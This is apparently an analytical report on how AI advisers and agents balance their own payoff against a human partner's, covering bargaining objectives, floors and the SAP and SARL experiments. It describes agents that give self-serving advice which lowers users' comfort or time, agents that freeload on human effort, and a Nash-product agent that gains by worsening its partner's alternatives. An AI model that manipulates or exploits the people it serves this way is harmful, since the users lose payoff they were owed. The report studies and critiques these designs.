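On the four roads of the navigation example, this agent recommends the ring road, worth 7 to the driver and 6 to the app. Suppose the operator subtracts running costs of 8 from the app's payoff on every road. This shouldn't affect the advice, since the costs are the same on all four. But the app's payoff on the ring road is now −2, far below the driver's 7, so the app switches to the back road, where the driver gets 2.

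### Products and minimums

Bargaining theory offers an objective that needs no common unit. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is

(u_A − d_A) × (u_H − d_H)

where d_A and d_H are the payoffs at the disagreement point. If both are zero, the product for the division is x(10 − x), which is largest at 5. Counting the human's payoff in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100 and changes nothing. Raising the agent's factor to the power w and the human's to the power 1 − w gives the agent a share of exactly w, so here w = 0.6 really does produce a 60:40 split.

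As Baumann explains, the unweighted product is the only rule that satisfies all four of these conditions: it selects an efficient outcome, treats the parties symmetrically, doesn't depend on the choice of units, and gives the same result if someone removes an unselected option. The last condition means an operator can't shift the result by adding a terrible fifth road, as it could when each payoff was divided by its range.

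An agent can instead manipulate the disagreement point. If it makes the human lose 4 units by walking away, the product becomes x(14 − x), and the agent's share, x, rises from 5 to 7. An agent that maximises the Nash product therefore gains from making its partner's alternatives worse, and a more powerful agent has more ways to do this.

Bargaining theorists also disagree about which rule is fair. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. If the human can use at most 5 of the 10 units, maximizing the Nash product still gives them 5, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them 3.3. Baumann warns that cooperation can break down when the two sides sincerely believe in different rules, even if both know all the payoffs.

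Maximin is simpler. It maximises the smaller of the two payoffs, which on the division again gives 5 each. *Social Preferences* (2000), an early version of Charness and Rabin's study, calls people's choices "quasi-maximin" because participants made sacrifices for everyone but especially for whoever had least. Full maximin ignores the better-off party, which can greatly reduce that party's payoff.

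Suppose the agent gets a payoff of only 0.25 from each unit it keeps, while the human gets 1. Under maximin, the agent takes 8 of the 10 units so that both get a payoff of 2. A weighted sum with w = 0.6 gives the human all 10, because each unit adds 0.4 to the total if the human gets it and only 0.15 if the agent does. Maximin therefore gives the agent more resources when it uses them poorly, which leaves less for the human.

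### One formula for all three

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for the partner with concern for equality. The paper bears the heading of a 2022 conference but went online in July 2026. With w for the self-weight and p for the fairness setting, the formula is

U = (w · u_A^p + (1 − w) · u_H^p)^(1/p)

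At p = 1, this objective is the plain weighted sum. (The paper's text gives p = 0 for that case, which doesn't match the formula.) It becomes the weighted Nash product as p approaches 0, and maximin as p falls towards minus infinity. With w = 0.6, the agent's share of the 10 units is 10 at p = 1, 6.9 at p = 0.5, 6 near p = 0, and 5.5 at p = −1. A designer can therefore use p to adjust how strongly the agent favors equality, separately from the weight w on its own payoff.

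Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simulated worlds. In Cleanup, the agents earn a reward for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples stop growing back in any area the agents have picked bare. The new agents had w = 0.3 in both worlds, with p = 0.2 in Cleanup and p = 0.6 in Harvest. The table shows the pair's combined reward per time step. The Cleanup results are from a harder version in which half of the cleaning attempts failed.

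| Agents' objective | Cleanup | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for partner and equality | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Average of both rewards (w = 0.5) | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Own reward only (w = 1) | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |

The agents that maximised the average reward always ended up with one cleaning the river and the other picking apples. A weighted sum doesn't penalise this, because the total doesn't depend on who does the work. In further tests at w = 0.3, lowering p made the rewards and the cleaning more equal but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning.

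The comparison somewhat favors the new objective because the researchers searched for good values of w and p but fixed w at 0.5 for the average-reward agents. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the lower self-weight. The Harvest results come from a single random starting point. Both agents in each pair had the same objective, and no people took part, so the study can't show what happens when a human free-rides on a fair-minded partner.

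The formula also handles losses poorly. Fractional powers don't work on negative numbers, so Wei and colleagues apply the formula to gains and losses separately and subtract the loss result from the gain result. This reverses the preference for equality for losses. With w = 0.6 and p = 0.5, splitting a loss of 10 evenly scores −5, while putting all of it on the human scores −1.6, so an agent built to share gains fairly would put the whole loss on its partner.

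### Floors

All the objectives so far trade the human's payoff against something else. With a floor, the agent instead maximises its own payoff among the options that leave the human with at least some amount f. If f = 3, the agent keeps 7 of the 10 units.

Under a weighted sum, the agent will harm the human if its own gain is large enough. In the square-root version of the division with w = 0.6, the human gets 3.1 units. If an advertiser makes each outcome worth ten times as much to the agent, the human's share falls to 0.04 units. With a floor of 3 units, the human still gets 3, however much the advertiser pays. In effect, the floor is a partner weight that rises as far as needed to keep the human's share at f.

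If the floor f is the no-agent baseline, the agent can't exploit the human by that benchmark. In the navigation example, a floor of 0 makes an app with w = 0.7 choose the back road instead of the detour.

A floor does not protect the human's payoff above f, so an agent with no other concern for its partner will push them down to exactly that level whenever it gains by doing so. The table shows that combining the floor with a weighted sum helps in some cases. It lists the units the human receives in three versions of the division: the plain one, the one where sharing wastes a unit, and the one where the agent gets only a quarter as much from each unit.

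| Objective | Plain division | Sharing wastes a unit | Agent gets a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Charness–Rabin, ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Nash product | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Maximin | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Floor of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6, with a floor of 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

An agent that is unsure what the human will get has to give up more of its own payoff to meet a floor. Suppose the floor is 3 and the errors in the agent's estimates of the human's payoff are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the agent aims for exactly 3, the human ends up below the floor half the time. To meet the floor 95% of the time, it has to aim for about 4.6, which cuts its own share from 7 to 5.4. With a standard deviation of 5, it would have to aim for 11.2, which is more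 than the 10 units available. The designer therefore needs a fallback for cases where no option meets the floor, such as having the agent decline to act.

The designer could require only that the human's average payoff reach the floor. The agent gives up nothing extra, but this again allows the trade-off that the floor was meant to prevent. A coin toss that gives the human either 6 units or none averages 3, so it would meet a floor of 3. Requiring the floor to hold in every possible case rules out almost everything, because any road might have an accident on it.

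### Where to put the floor

How much the floor protects the human depends on its level, and some natural-sounding levels are very low. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) proposes a benchmark for assistants that work with the same person for a long time. The benchmark is the human's lowest payoff among the Nash equilibria that no other equilibrium beats for both parties. Altruistic regret is this benchmark minus the human's actual payoff, summed over all rounds. The agent tries to minimise this regret, and its own payoff is not part of the objective.

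Low altruistic regret gives the human real protection only in games where every efficient equilibrium treats the human reasonably well. Suppose the agent and the human each name the number of units they want, and both get nothing if the total exceeds 10. One equilibrium is for the agent to demand 10 and the human 0, because the human can't gain by asking for more. The benchmark is then 0, so an agent that takes everything has no altruistic regret.

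Çelikok and colleagues also describe how to keep the regret low. The agent first imitates how people in the relevant group deal with one another until it learns its partner's preferences. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best response leaves the partner about as well off as during the imitation. The number of recorded interactions the agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole relationship.

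This is a mathematical proof that nobody has tested in conversation. It assumes that people adapt well enough to do almost as well as they would have by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight, and that pairs of people in the group reliably reach efficient equilibria.

For a product with many users, the designer must also decide whose payoff the floor protects. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) require "uplift", meaning that every type of user must do better on average with the algorithm than alone, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, the algorithm picks a shortlist and the user chooses from it, sometimes making mistakes. The algorithm has no payoff of its own, so the only conflicts are between users. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the shortlist that maximises total welfare follows the majority and can leave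 the minority worse off than choosing alone.

An algorithm that doesn't share a user's exact preferences can sometimes help them more than one that does. In one example, Alice likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3, but confuses the first two 10% of the time. She has the same 10% chance of error if the algorithm shortlists her two favourites, but no chance of error if it shortlists routes 1 and 3.

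Requiring uplift reduced average welfare only slightly in Song and colleagues' simulations. The largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954, or about 3.5%, in a case where most users had similar tastes. Checking whether uplift is possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Uplift is sometimes impossible, for example when users' favourites differ so much that they can't all fit on one shortlist. Adding a little randomness to the shortlist can help, because the minority's favourite then appears occasionally and the majority can easily ignore it.

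These results assume that the designer knows how common each type of user is, and that all users care equally strongly about getting their favourite. The algorithm guarantees each user at least what they would achieve alone, so the people who choose worst without help get the lowest guarantee.

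## Setting the weight by simulating the user

After settling the units and the formula, a designer still has to choose the weight, w. Azaria and colleagues built a simulated user, ran their adviser against it at every weight from 0 to 1, and kept the weight at which the adviser itself did best. The result was SAP (Social agent for Advice Provision), the route adviser from earlier sections. They tested it on real people in two experiments and also recorded how those people fared.

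### The advice game

SAP's commuters choose among four roads. The driver's payoff falls with the minutes a trip takes, and the agent's with the litres of fuel it burns. The driver learns the travel time only for the road taken. After each trip there is a 0.96 chance of another, so a game lasts 25 trips on average, about a month of commuting.

The best road for the driver averages 52 minutes and 8 litres of fuel, and is the worst for the agent. The road that uses the least fuel averages 72 minutes and 4 litres. The other two average 64 minutes with 6 litres and 84 minutes with 4.4 litres. The best road for each side changes with daily conditions.

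An agent that minimized only today's fuel use would always recommend the road that uses the least. Azaria and colleagues expected drivers to learn to ignore such advice. The agent therefore gives weight to the driver's time, accepting higher fuel use now so that the driver will listen to its advice later. In a summary of his doctoral research, Azaria (2012) wrote that a person will most likely ignore any advice when their interests and the agent's are opposed.

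### The simulated driver

To find out how quickly bad advice drives people away, the researchers collected 2,250 trips from 90 people. Some got advice that was always best for the driver, some got advice that was always best for the agent, and some got none. The researchers then compared four models of how past trips affect the next choice. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a trip's influence fades quickly at first and slowly later, fit best.

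The model keeps a running score for each of the four roads and a fifth score for following the advice. Low scores are good. On day t, an option's score is

C(t) = Σ cost(t′) / (δ · (t − t′)), summed over all earlier days t′

where δ is a constant and cost(t′) is the travel time on day t′ if the driver chose that option, or a fixed default value if not. Yesterday's trip counts twice as much as the trip the day before, and ten times as much as a trip ten days ago.

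The simulated driver doesn't always pick the option with the best score. Each option's chance is proportional to exp(−λ · C), where C is its score (lower is better) and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. The five options are the four roads and following the advice, so the recommended road can be chosen in two ways. When all five scores are equal, the driver takes the recommended road 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, so even mediocre advice has a good deal of influence. If the adviser's record is terrible, the driver stops choosing to follow the advice, and with the roads' scores still equal, each road has a 25% chance.

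### The search

SAP recommends the road with the lowest value of

(1 − w) · (travel time / average travel time) + w · (fuel / average fuel)

which is the blended objective written for costs. The search tried w = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and ran 10,000 simulated drivers through a full game at each value, just over a million drivers in all. It kept the weight with the lowest average fuel use, which was 0.58.

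The trade-offs below are this report's own calculations, which scale time and fuel by their plain averages across the four roads, 68 minutes and 5.6 litres. At w = 0.58, SAP will make a driver's trip up to 17 minutes longer to save one litre. At w = 0.29, the limit is 5 minutes. On a day when every road is at its average, SAP with w = 0.58 recommends the 72-minute road. No weight would make it recommend the 64-minute road that day, because that road lies in the kind of dent described in the previous section.

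SAP sometimes puts the driver first. On one day in the experiment, it recommended a road that used 4.19 litres of fuel and took 18 minutes over one that used 3 litres and took 43 minutes, and the driver accepted. On the next trip, SAP recommended a road that used only 1.6 litres but took 31 minutes, and the driver accepted again.

Azaria and colleagues also ran the search with a cruder human model, an ε-greedy driver, which takes whichever option has the best record so far, apart from an occasional random choice. With this model, the search returned w = 0.29. This is probably because an ε-greedy driver abandons the advice almost completely once some road has a slightly better record, so the agent has to make its advice the best option. The hyperbolic driver moves away from the advice gradually, so the agent can favor its own payoff more.

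For comparison, the researchers built an agent that used no weight and chose each recommendation by planning ahead to minimise its own fuel use over the whole game. Exact planning was impossible because the best advice could depend on everything that had happened so far, so the agent sampled possible futures instead.

### The route experiment

Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each earned 12 cents plus a bonus of 5 to 50 cents, with larger bonuses for shorter average trips. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules, and the researchers told them that the adviser's goal differed from their own.

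| Adviser | w | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Best for driver | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| SAP, ε-greedy model | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| SAP, hyperbolic model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Best for agent | 1 | 5.88 | 64.32 | 31.0% |
| Planner | – | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |

SAP with w = 0.58 used significantly less fuel than every other agent. Purely selfish advice saved little because drivers mostly ignored it. They took the recommended road 31.0% of the time, not much more than the quarter or so expected if they had paid no attention to the advice and chosen among the four roads on their own.

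The planner did worse than SAP for both sides. It used more fuel, and its drivers took 2.3 minutes longer. So the agent lost nothing by putting an explicit weight on the driver's time rather than relying on sophisticated selfishness, at least when the planning was approximate.

The experiment has some limits. It had 123 people in six conditions, an average of about 20 each, but Azaria and colleagues don't give the size of each group. A slow trip cost participants a fraction of a cent. The participants were new, but Azaria and colleagues report that these participants drove the same road instances used to train the models, so the results are weaker evidence about other roads.

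### Who received the gain

SAP with w = 0.58 cut the agent's fuel use by 18% compared with giving no advice, while its drivers were 0.8 minutes slower, a difference too small to mean much. SAP with w = 0.29 cut fuel use by only 7%, but its drivers saved 7.4 minutes per trip, as much as drivers whose adviser served only them.

Adding the two costs, each divided by its plain average, gives a joint cost of 2.05 without advice and 1.86 with either version of SAP. The two weights thus produced almost exactly the same joint gain, but the drivers got 58% of it at w = 0.29 and the agent got all of it at w = 0.58.

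SAP with w = 0.58 leaves drivers about as well off as they would be with no agent, but about 8 minutes a trip worse off than under the best-for-partner benchmark. The version with w = 0.29 changes people's choices so that both sides benefit, as Azaria and colleagues write of the agent, but the version they recommend does not benefit both.

The no-agent baseline is also fairly weak. Participants without advice averaged 64 minutes, although someone who always took the fastest road would have averaged 52. They were new to the roads and had about a month to learn them. An experienced commuter would presumably already know the fastest road and have much more to lose by following SAP's advice.

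Drivers followed SAP's advice on half their trips even though it did nothing for them, but a driver in this game can't see the no-agent baseline. They can only compare the trips on which they followed the advice with the trips on which they didn't, when they chose without knowing the traffic. The agent therefore only has to look about as good as an uninformed guess for drivers to keep following its advice.

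### Why the search leaves the user so little

The driver's time matters to the search only through its effect on whether the driver follows later advice. As a simplified example with invented fuel savings, suppose very selfish advice saves 3 litres when followed, moderate advice saves 2 and considerate advice saves 0.6. At the acceptance rates from the table, 31.0%, 52.6% and 70.8%, the average savings per trip are 0.93, 1.05 and 0.42 litres, so the agent saves the most fuel with moderate advice. Drivers would follow considerate advice more often, but not often enough to make up for the smaller saving each time.

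The search therefore stops giving the driver more when a little more generosity would reduce the agent's payoff by more than the resulting future acceptance would add. That point depends on how drivers react, not on what they are owed. If drivers are slow to notice bad advice, or have poor alternatives, the best weight on the agent's own payoff rises.

The weight also depends on how long the relationship lasts. On the first day, the simulated driver has no record to judge by, so they have a 40% chance of following the advice, whatever the advice is. If the game were certain to end after one trip, the search would return w = 1.

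Azaria and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the driver's satisfaction as "a means to an end", and say they chose a confrontational setting to show how well the method works. They expect the weight to shift towards the user in longer relationships, and suggest that a designer who cares about user satisfaction should add it to the agent's own payoff. That would make the weighting at least partly intrinsic, but the designer would then have to choose how much to add, which the search was supposed to settle.

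Giving users stronger alternatives might also help. The drivers could ignore SAP but couldn't switch it off or consult another adviser. Azaria and colleagues planned in 2012 to study both options. A rival adviser with a lower self-weight would give drivers a better comparison for SAP than their own guesses, and SAP would have to match that adviser to keep them.

The warning that the adviser had a different goal probably protected the drivers too. It gave them a reason to watch how the advice turned out, and may partly explain why drivers followed just 63.6% of the advice even when the adviser served only them. Azaria and colleagues suspect that this adviser's advice looked too good to be true. The data for the human model came from people who had heard the warning. People who hadn't might trust the agent for longer, so a search based on their behaviour could settle on a higher self-weight.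 Chatbots that make sponsored recommendations, which a later section covers, don't always give such a clear warning.

### Climate control

The second experiment, in the 2016 version of the paper, is worse news for users. Azaria and colleagues asked 272 people to set the air conditioning in an imaginary car for 25 rounds each. Each round showed the heat load, from 1 to 6, and most participants also saw a recommended power level. They then chose a level from 1 to 10. The agent's cost was the power level. The user's score was twice their comfort minus the power level, where comfort ran from 0 to 10 and followed the formula

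comfort = 10 / (1 + exp(heat load − power level))

At a heat load of 4, for example, the user scores highest at power level 7, with about 12.1. Turning the power down to 5 saves the agent 2 units and lowers the user's score by 2.4.

People could now follow advice partway, moving towards the recommended level without reaching it, so the researchers needed a new human model. It included the user's trust in the adviser, which rose when following the advice had turned out better than ignoring it, and the user's gradual learning about which levels felt comfortable. The model from the route experiment fitted the new data worse than any other candidate, including one that assumed people simply respond to their true scores. A designer who sets the weight by simulation may therefore have to study users again for each new task. Shapira and Azaria later avoided the search by setting SARL's weight with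 a formula, described in the next section.

| Adviser | Participants | Power level | Comfort | User's score | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 5.202 | 8.744 | 12.289 | – |
| Best for user | 58 | 5.197 | 8.933 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| SAP | 55 | 3.952 | 7.466 | 11.02 | 34.5% |
| Best for agent | 47 | 4.437 | 7.843 | 11.264 | 19.5% |
| Planner | 55 | 4.361 | 7.996 | 11.652 | 33.8% |

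SAP again did best for the agent, cutting power use by 24% compared with no advice, but its users scored 10% lower than people who had no adviser. The agent gained 1.25 units and the user lost 1.27, so the advice moved payoff from the user to the agent without creating any joint gain. This counts as exploitation when measured against the no-agent baseline or either of the other two benchmarks.

SAP's users scored slightly lower than even the users of the purely selfish adviser. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but SAP may also have lowered its users' scores by giving advice that was reasonable enough to follow. People mostly ignored the selfish adviser, which always recommended level 1, a setting that would leave anyone sweltering on a hot day. Lowering w can't hurt a partner whose behaviour stays the same, but here it may have made people more willing to follow advice that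 left them less comfortable.

The planner in this experiment solved its problem exactly, after about 12 hours of computing, but SAP still beat it on power use. Azaria and colleagues point out that exact planning required a simpler human model, and that a planner relies on every detail of the model, including its errors, while SAP uses the model only to pick one number. However, the planner's users did better than SAP's by 0.63 points, the reverse of the road results.

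### A test in a real car

*Adaptive Advice in Automobile Climate Control Systems* (Rosenfeld, Azaria and colleagues, 2015) tested a version of SAP in a Chevrolet Volt parked in a hot garage. Each of 45 people sat in the car for three ten-minute sessions with SAP, a rival planning agent or no adviser. There was no formula for the participants' comfort, so this version instead used the predicted probability that the driver would accept the advice.

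The rival cut energy use by 33% compared with no advice. SAP cut it by 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, SAP's advice would have reduced energy use by 34% and the rival's by 23%. Drivers had to press a button to try the advice. They tried 67% of SAP's suggestions in the first session but only 59% in the third, while they kept trying more than 80% of the rival's.

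SAP's weight again came from a search over simulated drivers, but this time the search seems to have made the agent so selfish that it reduced its own payoff. The human model may be the cause. In earlier data, it had correctly identified 85% of the suggestions that drivers accepted but only 59% of those they rejected, so the simulated drivers may have accepted suggestions more readily than real ones. With only 15 people per adviser, other explanations are possible.

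Because the formula uses acceptance in place of comfort, the partner weight does not directly protect comfort. The formula counts a driver who dislikes the heat but rarely refuses a suggestion as comfortable. Rosenfeld and colleagues report energy use and button presses but no comfort ratings, so even the rival's 33% saving may have come partly from making drivers less comfortable.

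## Setting the weight by formula

Azaria and colleagues simulated about a million drivers to choose SAP's weight, and each new task would need another search. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, Shapira and Azaria (2022) instead calculate the weight from the correlation between the agent's scores and the human's, and from the accuracy of the agent's human model. Their agent, SARL (Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning), counts its partner's payoff mainly to make up for errors in its own predictions, whereas SAP counts the driver's time to keep the driver's trust.

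### Why a wrong human model favours generosity

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Practising on thousands of people is expensive, so designers usually collect a small set of human games, train a human model on it and let the agent practise against the model. The model will contain errors, and an agent that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to find plans that look good only because of those errors. Azaria calls this overestimation bias.

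In an invented example, an agent can push forward or make room. If it pushes forward and the human waits, the agent gets 10 and the human gets 2. If it pushes forward and the human refuses to wait, the agent gets 0 and the human gets 6. Making room gives each of them 7. Using a model of the human that predicts an 80% chance of waiting, a selfish agent expects 8 from pushing forward, so it does. But the human gets more by refusing to wait. If they wait only 40% of the time, the agent averages 4, less than the 7 it would get by making room.

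With w = 0.5, pushing forward scores 5.4 and making room scores 7, so the agent makes room and gets the 7 it expected. People tend to depart from predictions in their own favour, so when a plan already suits the human, the agent less often gets a lower payoff than it expected. Shapira and Azaria also expect people to take revenge on a selfish agent, even when doing so lowers their own payoff.

The part of the argument about surprises is as much a reason to predict the human better as it is to be generous. A selfish agent that knew the human preferred 6 to 2 would make room too. SARL's weight compensates for a model that lacks this information. The notebook *coping with complexity* describes a precedent, a 1984 paper in which Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod showed that an agent with wrong or incomplete beliefs can do better by changing what it wants.

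### Deriving the weight

Let μ be the human model's accuracy, meaning how often it correctly predicts the human's next move, and let ρ be the correlation between the two players' total scores. Shapira and Azaria use two reference points for the agent's own total reward, a high value H and a low value L. To simplify the algebra, let v be the agent's expected total reward, rescaled so that L is 0 and H is 1.

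They assume that serving itself earns the agent μ, because its plans work only as well as its predictions. Serving the human earns the agent ρ, because the human cooperates fully and the agent benefits to the extent that the two scores move together. Mixing the two in proportion to the weight gives

v = w · μ + (1 − w) · ρ

This is a straight line in w, so the best weight is 1 if μ is larger than ρ and 0 if it is smaller. A compromise is never best. But Shapira and Azaria doubt that the model would stay accurate once the agent used it to plan selfishly. They therefore assume that accuracy falls steadily as w rises, to half its original value at w = 1:

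v = w · μ(1 − w/2) + (1 − w) · ρ = ρ + (μ − ρ)w − μw²/2

The slope of this curve is μ − ρ − μw. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight:

w = 1 − ρ/μ

For example, w is 0.5 when the correlation is 0.4 and the accuracy is 0.8. The agent becomes more generous when the two players' scores are more strongly correlated, and more selfish when it predicts people more accurately.

### How much depends on the assumptions

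Shapira and Azaria also tried having accuracy fall to zero at w = 1. They chose a fall by half because it seemed more realistic, without measuring how fast accuracy falls. The best weight depends on this untested assumption. If accuracy falls by a fraction c at w = 1, the best weight is (1 − ρ/μ)/(2c), up to a maximum of 1. In the example with ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.8, a fall to zero gives w = 0.25 (a mostly generous agent), a fall by half gives 0.5, and a fall by a quarter gives 1 (a completely selfish agent).

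If accuracy doesn't fall, the first equation applies, and the best weight is 1 whenever μ exceeds ρ. In this derivation, the partner benefits only because selfish behaviour makes the agent's predictions less accurate or because the two scores are highly correlated.

The derivation also treats a blended agent as if it spent a fraction w of its effort on itself and the rest on the human, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum picks one plan. As the navigation example showed, a small change in w can move it to a very different plan or change nothing.

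Correlation is also a poor measure of shared interests. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road where one must wait for the other. The driver who waits ends with 22 points and the other with 26, and each loses 100 in a collision. If nobody crashes, one driver's gain is always the other's loss, and the correlation between their scores is −1. If 10% of games end in a crash, the correlation is about 0.99, because crashes hurt both drivers far more than waiting does. The rules are the same in both cases, but past crashes make the drivers' interests look almost identical.

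With an accuracy of 0.85, the formula gives a weight of about 2.2 for the road without crashes and −0.17 for the road with them. At 2.2, the agent would give something up to hurt the human, and at −0.17 it would give something up to hurt itself. The formula gives a negative weight whenever ρ exceeds μ. A designer would presumably use 0 instead, which causes a different problem described below.

The formula also returns the same w whether the human's payoff is in dollars or cents, because neither correlation nor accuracy has units. But the choice of unit changes how that w balances the human's payoff against the agent's. Shapira and Azaria avoid this problem in their experiments by scoring both players with the same rules.

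### The narrow road

The first experiment uses a grid of two rows and six columns. A human and an agent start at opposite ends of the upper row and must swap places. Either can drop into the lower row to let the other pass, but neither can advance there. If they collide, the game ends and each player loses 100 points. A player earns 30 points for reaching the far end and loses 1 point for each turn before that.

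Shapira and Azaria recruited 470 people through Mechanical Turk, and 446 finished. Each person played one game with one of seven agents, then rated that agent on several scales from 1 to 7. Each agent had about 64 players on average. Shapira and Azaria had already tested five of the agents in *Autonomous Agents for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021), so some comparisons may be between people recruited at different times.

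| Agent | w | Agent's score | Human's score | Rated aggressive | Rated generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | – | −2.29 | −0.86 | 3.94 | 4.23 |
| Aggressive | – | −16.27 | −18.40 | 5.04 | 3.28 |
| Semi-aggressive | – | −60.97 | −62.11 | 4.57 | 3.21 |
| Random | – | −59.40 | −57.62 | 3.51 | 4.01 |
| Selfish planner | 1 | −5.33 | −6.03 | 4.82 | 4.20 |
| Equal-weight planner | 0.5 | −2.35 | −4.09 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
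| SARL | 0.13 | 15.87 | 17.12 | 3.30 | 5.14 |

SARL scored significantly higher than every other agent and was the only one with a positive average. The selfish planner, the equal-weight planner and SARL used the same planning method and model of the human, so they differed only in the weight. People found SARL the least aggressive and most generous agent, though less predictable than most.

The scores mainly reflect collisions. If a safe crossing is worth about 24 points, these averages imply that SARL collided in roughly 6% of its games, the equal-weight planner in 21% and the selfish planner in 23%. With about 64 people per agent, roughly nine collisions would account for the whole gap between SARL and the equal-weight planner.

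Shapira and Azaria also tried w = 0. This agent immediately moved into the lower row and stayed there to avoid disturbing the human. The human then drove to their destination, which was directly above the agent, and blocked its way out. The agent lost a point per turn forever. This was consistent with its objective, since no move it made could raise the human's score further.

These results don't fit the curve behind the formula very well. At the ratio of ρ to μ that gives w = 0.13, the curve puts the result at w = 0 within 1% of the best possible result, measured on the scale from L to H, but in the game w = 0 did very badly. The curve also implies that lowering w from 1 to 0.5 produces 82% of the gain from lowering it to 0.13, but in the experiment it produced 14%. The 14% is very uncertain because each average depends on a handful of collisions, but the results still don't confirm the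 curve's shape.

The weight also predates the formula. In a September 2021 preprint, Shapira and Azaria reported the same road scores and the same w = 0.13, but calculated the weight as (1 − ρ)/2, without using the model's accuracy. That implies a correlation of 0.74, for which the newer formula also gives 0.13 if the accuracy is about 0.85. The road game therefore shows that a low weight worked, but it is not an independent test of the formula 1 − ρ/μ.

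When ρ is close to μ, small errors in either number can change w a lot. With a correlation of 0.74, w is 0.13 if the accuracy is 0.85, 0.06 if it is 0.79, and 0, the weight that left the agent stuck, if it is 0.74. Differences in accuracy of this size are normal. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports accuracies from 78% to 85% for one model on different parts of its data, which came from 190 people who were each asked to play 30 grid games.

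Neither player in the road game seems to have exploited the other. A human would get about 25 points either alone on the road or with the w = 0 agent, because the best thing an agent can do for a driver here is get out of the way. The no-agent baseline is therefore the same as the best-for-partner benchmark, and SARL's partners scored about 8 points below it. But most of that shortfall probably came from collisions, which lowered SARL's score just as much, and the two players ended with almost equal scores.

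### The cleaning game

The second experiment has a sharper conflict of interest. A human and an agent share a 10-by-10 grid with five pieces of dirt. Each starts with 50 points and loses 5 per turn for moving or 1 for staying still. When all the dirt is gone, each player gets 100 points regardless of who cleaned it, so each scores higher if the other does the work.

Shapira and Azaria recruited 412 people to play with seven agents on three maps, or about 20 people per agent on each map. Five of the agents followed simple rules, and the researchers built the human model from people's games with these five. The model correctly predicted 81% to 86.7% of moves in games set aside for checking. The other two agents, a selfish learner and SARL, both trained against this model, using the same neural-network method.

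The formula gave SARL a weight of 0.419 on the first map, 0.74 on the second and 0.615 on the third. Given the model's accuracy, these weights imply correlations of about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The older formula had given the same answer on the road, but on these maps it would have set the weights at about 0.26, 0.39 and 0.34, making SARL much more generous.

The table gives averages over the three maps. The scores appear to be in hundreds of points.

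| Agent | Agent's score | Human's score | Rated selfish | Rated collaborative | Turns per game the human stayed still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 5.26 | 2.6 |
| Goes to the closest dirt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 3.52 | 4.81 | 3.1 |
| Goes to the farthest dirt it can reach first | 0.50 | 0.53 | 4.59 | 3.41 | 2.3 |
| Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 9.1 |
| Moves at random | 0.24 | 0.26 | 5.70 | 3.08 | 4.9 |
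| Selfish learner (w = 1) | 1.10 | 0.11 | 6.13 | 2.95 | 8.8 |
| SARL | 1.19 | 0.64 | 5.37 | 3.76 | 1.21 |

The selfish learner scored almost exactly the same as the agent that never moves, so it had apparently learned to let the human do everything. SARL scored significantly higher than both, by 8 or 9 points, and its partners got 53 points more than theirs. The highest human scores came from the route planner, which followed an efficient route past the dirt. Shapira and Azaria find this unsurprising and describe the human's gain as "only a side-effect" of the agent's pursuit of its own score.

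People stayed still about nine times per game with the two freeloading agents, but only 1.21 times with SARL. Shapira and Azaria see the higher count as a sign of revenge and the lower one as a sign of successful collaboration, though they note that people may also stay still to make the other player do more. The counts also depend on game length, since a game takes longer when one player does all the cleaning, which leaves more turns to sit out.

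SARL's number may also be low because it found roughly how much help keeps a person working and offered little more. People rated its selfishness at 5.37 out of 7, much closer to their ratings of the freeloaders than of the route planner, yet they kept working for it. If all the games ended with the dirt gone, each player started from 150 points and lost points only for moving and waiting. On that assumption, SARL's partners accounted for 74% of the points lost, compared with 49% for the route planner's partners and 78% for the selfish learner's.

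Participants liked SARL best on the first map, where w was lowest, and least on the second, where w was highest. This fits the idea that people notice the weight, although the maps also differed in other ways.

### Whether SARL exploited its partners

The agent that never moves gives a good estimate of how people would do without an agent, because the human has to clean everything. Its partners got 0.11. They sometimes stayed still, which a person working alone would have no reason to do, and without that they might have got about 0.20. SARL's partners got 0.64, so SARL left people far better off than they would have been alone.

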